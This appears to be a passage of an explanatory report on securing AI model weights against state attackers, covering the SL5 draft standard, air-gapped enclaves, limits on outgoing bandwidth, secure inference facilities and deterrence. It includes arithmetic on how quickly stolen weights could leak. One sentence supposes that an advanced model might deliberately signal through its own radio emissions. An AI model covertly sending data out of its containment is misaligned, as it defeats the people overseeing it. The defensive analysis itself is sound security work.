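Tarn can't make every supplier strong enough to resist an intelligence service, and it can't stop a government from giving orders to companies on that government's territory. The most ambitious security plans are therefore designed so that a compromised supplier gains very little. They work much better against theft of the weights than against sabotage, and they would change how Tarn does business.

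### A network inside a network

The most detailed public plan is the draft standard for RAND's highest security level, SL5. Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need it. The draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

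The assumed attacker is in RAND's OC5 grade, which means it can put about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion into one operation. The assumed developer is close to automating AI research, so it gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

The design has four main parts:

- An outer network has no connection to the internet or any other outside system, an arrangement that engineers call an air gap. It can link several sites, including offices in cities, and researchers can try out new code there in confined environments.
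- Weight enclaves sit inside the outer network. Each one occupies a single site and contains the machines that need direct access to the weights. They run only code that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody can write code interactively there.
- Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave.
- Traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in a row, made by different companies.

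If Tarn adopted this design, it couldn't serve its best model to the public, because the outer network can't have any publicly accessible parts. It would probably keep that model for its own research and sell a weaker one. The customer with a full copy of the weights would have to give it up or build a facility to the same standard.

The pair of encryptors protects against theft better than a second chip supplier would, because a thief with a backdoor in one encryptor must still get past the other. The benefit shrinks if both makers use the same chip or the same encryption software, so Tarn would have to ask them. Thiergart and colleagues also list as an open question whether any long-distance link can be safe from a state, even with several encryptors.

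Their physical requirements are close to those for rooms where governments handle top-level secrets. Windows are banned unless safety rules require them, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Racks that process protected models must weaken radio signals by a factor of about ten billion, partly because an advanced model might deliberately signal through its own emissions.

A supply chain attack can cross an air gap. Around 2009 and 2010, a program called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on removable drives from contractors whose computers it had infected. It is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. The attackers needed previously unknown flaws in Windows and detailed knowledge of the plant's controllers. Tight control of incoming drives might have stopped the attack,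 and instruments that didn't depend on the infected controllers could have revealed it sooner.

Tarn would also have to bring in software and training data. A backdoor like the one in SolarWinds' update could still arrive, and although it couldn't contact its owners for instructions, a saboteur may not need to send any. Thiergart and colleagues want incoming data held in a separate staging area until automatic screening has cleared it, with people reviewing whatever the screening flags. They admit that no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

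### Demands on chip makers, and a gap

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to require security features in their contracts for accelerators. The chip must control its own memory without relying on the host computer, encrypt what it sends to other chips, refuse unsigned code, and prove its identity and software to a remote checker. It must also resist tampering wherever it handles unencrypted data, including in its computing cores. Tarn would then test a sample of the delivered chips to see whether these features work.

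That test could show that the memory protection blocks the host, but it couldn't rule out a hidden circuit, added by the foundry, that switches the protection off.

For most other hardware risks, the draft refers developers to SP 800-161, NIST's general guidance on supply chain risk. Six of the nine controls in the draft's supply chain chapter consist of a short topic summary and an instruction to apply that guidance. The six topics are using several suppliers, passing requirements down to subcontractors, assessing suppliers, inspecting parts, avoiding counterfeits and keeping a supplier inventory. These measures are sensible, and reusing an established document saves Tarn from learning a new one. But the guidance was written for organisations in general, while Tarn's hardest problems come from depending on very few factories.

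For example, the draft calls for "compensating supply chain risk mitigations" if the market doesn't offer enough suppliers, but it doesn't specify any. It suggests X-rays and electrical tests for delivered parts, which would probably miss a Trojan made by swapping two lookalike cells. It also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which private companies can use only if they have a government contract.

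Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other security mechanism, and they want chip makers to use anti-tamper technology at every stage. But that relies on the companies an attacker might have compromised. The supply chain questions in their appendix concern incoming data, and none is about finding an altered circuit.

### How slowly can 2 terabytes leave?

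The limit on outgoing data is the strongest part of the design because it doesn't depend on trusting the accelerators. A Trojan, a malicious package or a stolen password can each give a thief access to the weights, but if the network is the only way out, the same limit applies whichever method the thief used.

Tarn's 2 terabytes are 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, about the speed of a fast home connection, a full copy would take at least 4.4 hours to send out. At 1 megabit per second, it would take 185 days. A thief can shorten the transfer by shrinking the model first or choosing a smaller one. The table assumes that Tarn also has a model with 50 billion weights. "Shrunk" means storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

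| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn's main model | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| The same model, shrunk | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| The smaller model | 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| The smaller model, shrunk | 25 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 2 days |

Shrinking usually makes a model somewhat worse, but a thief might accept that. Tarn should therefore set its limit according to the smallest copy worth stealing. It should also add up the limits on all its enclaves, because a thief could take a different part of the model from each. Ten enclaves, each limited to 1 megabit per second, could together leak the full model in under 19 days.

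Even 185 days isn't long for an attacker who can spend years. If Tarn wanted the shrunken copy of its main model to take three years to steal, it would have to limit total outbound traffic to about 42 kilobits per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1,300 tokens per second, enough for 26 AI agents each writing 50 tokens per second. Compressing the text would allow more, but not enough for a popular public service.

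Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the size of the allowance, but they suggest ways to use less of it. Tarn could discard the model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answers, or keep systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. It could also have its best model write only a high-level plan for a weaker model outside to carry out. They warn that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

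In practice, theft would take longer than these minimum times. Tarn's own work would use part of the link, and a thief who used the rest would have to hide the extra traffic from Tarn's monitoring. The link would carry the stolen data only as far as the outer network, which has no outside connection, so the thief would still need a person, a drive or a hidden transmitter to get it out of the building.

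All of this assumes that the limiter works.

| Compromised supplier | What the limit still prevents | What the supplier could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator maker | Sending out the whole model quickly | Corrupt results, or leak keys and other short secrets |
| Author of a package used in an enclave | Sending out the whole model quickly | Corrupt results, or leak keys and other short secrets |
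| Maker of the limiter | Nothing, if the maker can lift the limit | Let another attacker's traffic through |
| Courier carrying encrypted drives | Nothing, because the drives don't pass through it | Steal the weights if an accomplice has the keys |

Tarn has a much better chance of checking a limiter than of checking an accelerator, because a limiter has one simple job and Tarn can measure whether data ever leaves faster than it should. Tarn could choose a link that is physically incapable of going faster, whatever its software settings. With a more complicated device, a hidden command might still remove the limit after years of normal behaviour, so there is good reason to put two limiters from different makers in series.

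Like other defences that rely on the size of the weights, the bandwidth limit doesn't protect training methods. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, says these can be a couple of lines of code. Even a kilobyte would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in about 8 milliseconds.

### Stricter designs for a finished model

A developer that only needs to run a finished model can build something simpler. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for this, divided into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, would connect parts of the system. The rules for exchanging data between the parts would be formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to meet their specification.

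A data diode on the inbound link would stop a question from opening a channel back out. Tarn would presumably need a second, speed-limited diode facing the other way to let the answers out. Formal verification can rule out mistakes in the design, but not changes made later at the foundry.

RAND says proven technologies are enough to build these facilities today, though it recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. It recommends using the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for most other uses.

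Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reach similar trade-offs by asking first which losses the owner can't accept, and then how an attacker might cause them. Their data centre would run intermittently and tolerate delays. It would have no networking, few staff on site and tight restrictions on what could enter. They see limited promise in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, and prefer to remove every feature the job doesn't need. This suits supply chains well, because Tarn doesn't have to trust the supplier of a part it has left out.

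The secure weight module would shrink the protected area further. Gekker and colleagues describe it as a sealed hardware device that stores the weights and does all the calculations with them. It would have no operating system or drivers, and would accept only a small set of commands built into the hardware. The weights would sit in write-once memory, with fixed paths to the part that handles questions and answers. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected, and the device could erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

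This would help with the cheap memory attacks on current servers, since a technician couldn't clip a device onto an exposed bus. It would also be hard to build. Banks already use sealed modules to protect cryptographic keys, but those contain fairly simple chips, while this one would have to contain the equivalent of a full GPU. Tarn's model is too large for one GPU, so Tarn would need a very large module or many modules with protected links between them.

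| Design | What it is for | What the developer gives up | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft | Training, research and internal use | Public access to the model, free choice of software near the weights, and easy training across several sites | 2028 or 2029, if work starts now |
| Secure inference data centre | Running a finished model | Most outside connections, frequent software changes and easy physical access | Buildable now, according to RAND |
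| Secure weight module | Running a finished model in sealed hardware | Training, flexible software and easy repair | Probably several years away |

Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance that could withstand a state, and suggest keeping the loss of speed below 10%. They also want to limit the module's output, for instance by returning only the most likely next words and withholding the model's reasoning. Otherwise a customer could distil the model without touching the weights. Tarn would still have to trust the module's designer and foundry. Sealing the module may concentrate that trust, because Tarn couldn't open it to see what it was doing.

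### Where developers stand

Developers publish little that would let an outsider place them on RAND's scale. Anthropic describes confidential inference, which processes encrypted data only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy, as part of its effort to protect its weights. It published the details with Pattern Labs (now Irregular).

Anthropic said in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, that it had introduced early limits on outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights. The standard it was following then didn't cover states that specifically target the company.

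Other developers had promised less. Nevo reports in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI hadn't committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that could significantly increase biological or chemical terrorism. Both companies may have changed their commitments since then, and a company's actual security can be better or worse than its published plan.

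Outsiders' estimates are also rough. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said that this was her own estimate and that nobody had published the information. On the related problem of protecting training methods, RAND thinks most leading developers might already have the measures in its lower levels.

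Nevo argues that no existing facility can make full use of a leading model while also defending it against a state's highest-priority operation. Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, analyses threats and security gaps in AI data centres and gives basic recommendations.

### Can anyone protect a file in use?

Some security specialists think SL5 is impossible. Tarn's weights can't be locked away like an unused file, because they have to be readable inside thousands of chips every day, and a state could exploit the families, debts and secrets of the people who run those chips. These critics doubt that any set of measures would hold for two years against a powerful state determined to get the weights. They also expect companies to weaken the plan. A company told that it needs full isolation may allow a few exceptions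 and still call the network isolated.

They are right about guarantees, but SL5 is a weaker claim than that. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. Suppose that means an 80% chance of keeping the weights from one determined state for two years. If three states tried independently, the chance would fall to 0.8³, or about 51%. Tarn might still find this worthwhile, because without it, losing the weights could be nearly certain, and a model may be worth much less after two years.

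No direct evidence supports 80% or any other figure, because nobody has built the full system and let a team with a state's abilities attack it. Gekker and colleagues say no commercial testing service can fully imitate such an attacker, so a convincing test would probably need a government's help. They suggest giving testers an insider's password, physical access and full knowledge of the system to make up for the skills the testers lack.

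The objection about exceptions is harder to answer. An emergency remote connection for a chip company's engineers could undo the air gap, and Tarn would be under the most pressure to allow one when thousands of expensive accelerators had stopped working. A written rule against such connections won't help much unless somebody has the authority to leave the machines off.

### The price in research speed

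Isolation slows research. Engineers couldn't simply download a new package, and code that touched the weights would have to wait for testing and a signature. Thiergart said in her talk that the strict compartments used in secret government programmes would lower AI companies' productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

Training across several sites would suffer most, because the enclaves can't connect directly over a network. Anything too large for the outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative possibility, that sites could combine their results once a day, and acknowledge that some distributed training may be infeasible.

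Supporters reply that developers can prepare now and take on most of this burden later. Nevo wants the United States to develop the tools and facilities without immediately requiring anyone to use them, which he argues wouldn't slow AI progress by itself. Researchers can also still experiment quickly on the outer network with anything that doesn't need direct access to the weights.

This reply is only partly convincing. Preparing full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars by Nevo's estimate, and he thinks government support would be necessary. A state could also steal the weights during the six months it takes to switch over. Tarn would have a strong reason to wait a little longer if its rivals hadn't switched. Nevo himself describes this as a race to the bottom, in which a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

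A pilot would be easier to justify. Nevo suggests starting with small facilities that run models but don't train them, which is close to what RAND proposed a year later. Tarn could move one especially dangerous model into such a facility and keep the rest of its research as it is.

### The limits of private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues would sort staff into five sensitivity levels, with stricter checks and monitoring at each higher level. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People at the top two levels would also face interviews, and Tarn would interview people who know them. The checks would recur every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

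A private company can't search intelligence files or compel anyone to answer, so a well-prepared foreign agent might pass its vetting. Thiergart and colleagues say developers may need government help. But Thiergart considers the American clearance process too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff aren't US citizens.

The draft proposes giving each person less power. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and visiting repair engineers must have an escort. This works even if Tarn doesn't know which employee is disloyal, as long as a state hasn't recruited both people involved. The approach is much less useful outside Tarn's buildings. The draft would extend its sensitivity levels to outside developers' staff, but Tarn is unlikely to persuade a foundry to let it interview everyone who can open a layout file.

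### Would deterrence do more?

A government could instead try to deter other states from attacking. Gekker and colleagues propose that the United States prepare a detailed, mostly secret plan for responding to theft or sabotage of AI systems, and issue a shorter public warning. Responses might include sanctions and diplomatic measures. No US office is currently responsible for this work, and private companies own most of the systems at risk, so other states may not know what consequences they would face for an attack.

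For a state that thinks only about costs and benefits, stealing the weights is worthwhile if:

value of the weights > cost of the operation + (chance of being caught × penalty)

Suppose a state values Tarn's weights at $2 billion and would spend $100 million to steal them. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least $19 billion to deter it. If the chance is 50%, $3.8 billion is enough. Better detection therefore reduces the penalty needed, and deterrence seems unlikely to work well without it. If most state attacks do stay secret, the 10% case may be more realistic.

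"Caught" here also has to mean caught convincingly. Gekker and colleagues think the US government usually works out who carried out a major attack but finds it harder to prove this in public. A hidden change to a chip might be especially hard to attribute, because several companies in different countries would have handled the chip. A public warning could also backfire by confirming which companies are worth attacking.

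The experts still ranked deterrence first for importance, with a score of 46.89, narrowly ahead of sharing threat intelligence with AI developers at 46.75. Confidential computing scored 42.73 and the secure weight module 35.54.

The importance scores came from a workshop with only 14 participants, recruited largely through professional networks. They rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. If one participant had changed a 4 to a 5, that project's average would have risen by at least six points, over 40 times the gap between first and second place. The participants also disagreed more about deterrence than about most other projects. The ranking is reasonable evidence that these experts took deterrence seriously, but it doesn't show that they preferred it to intelligence sharing.

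The order also changes when effort counts. Seven other experts estimated how hard each project would be, and the researchers calculated:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Deterrence scored 0.18, the secure weight module 0.03 and confidential computing 0.02. A public collection of security guidance scored 2.29, although its importance was only 8.75. The formula gives higher scores to easy work that few others are doing, so a low score doesn't mean a project is a bad idea.

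Three of the authors declare that they work for Irregular, which sells AI security audits, and two of them own shares as founders. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave independent reviewers the full list of interests and asked them to look for bias. These interests give more reason for caution about the high rankings for audits and agent controls than about deterrence, which neither company appears to sell.

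Deterrence also does not stop a government from ordering a supplier on its own territory to help it. If that government had also promised to punish thieves, Tarn would have to rely on the courts or keep its weights out of the supplier's reach.
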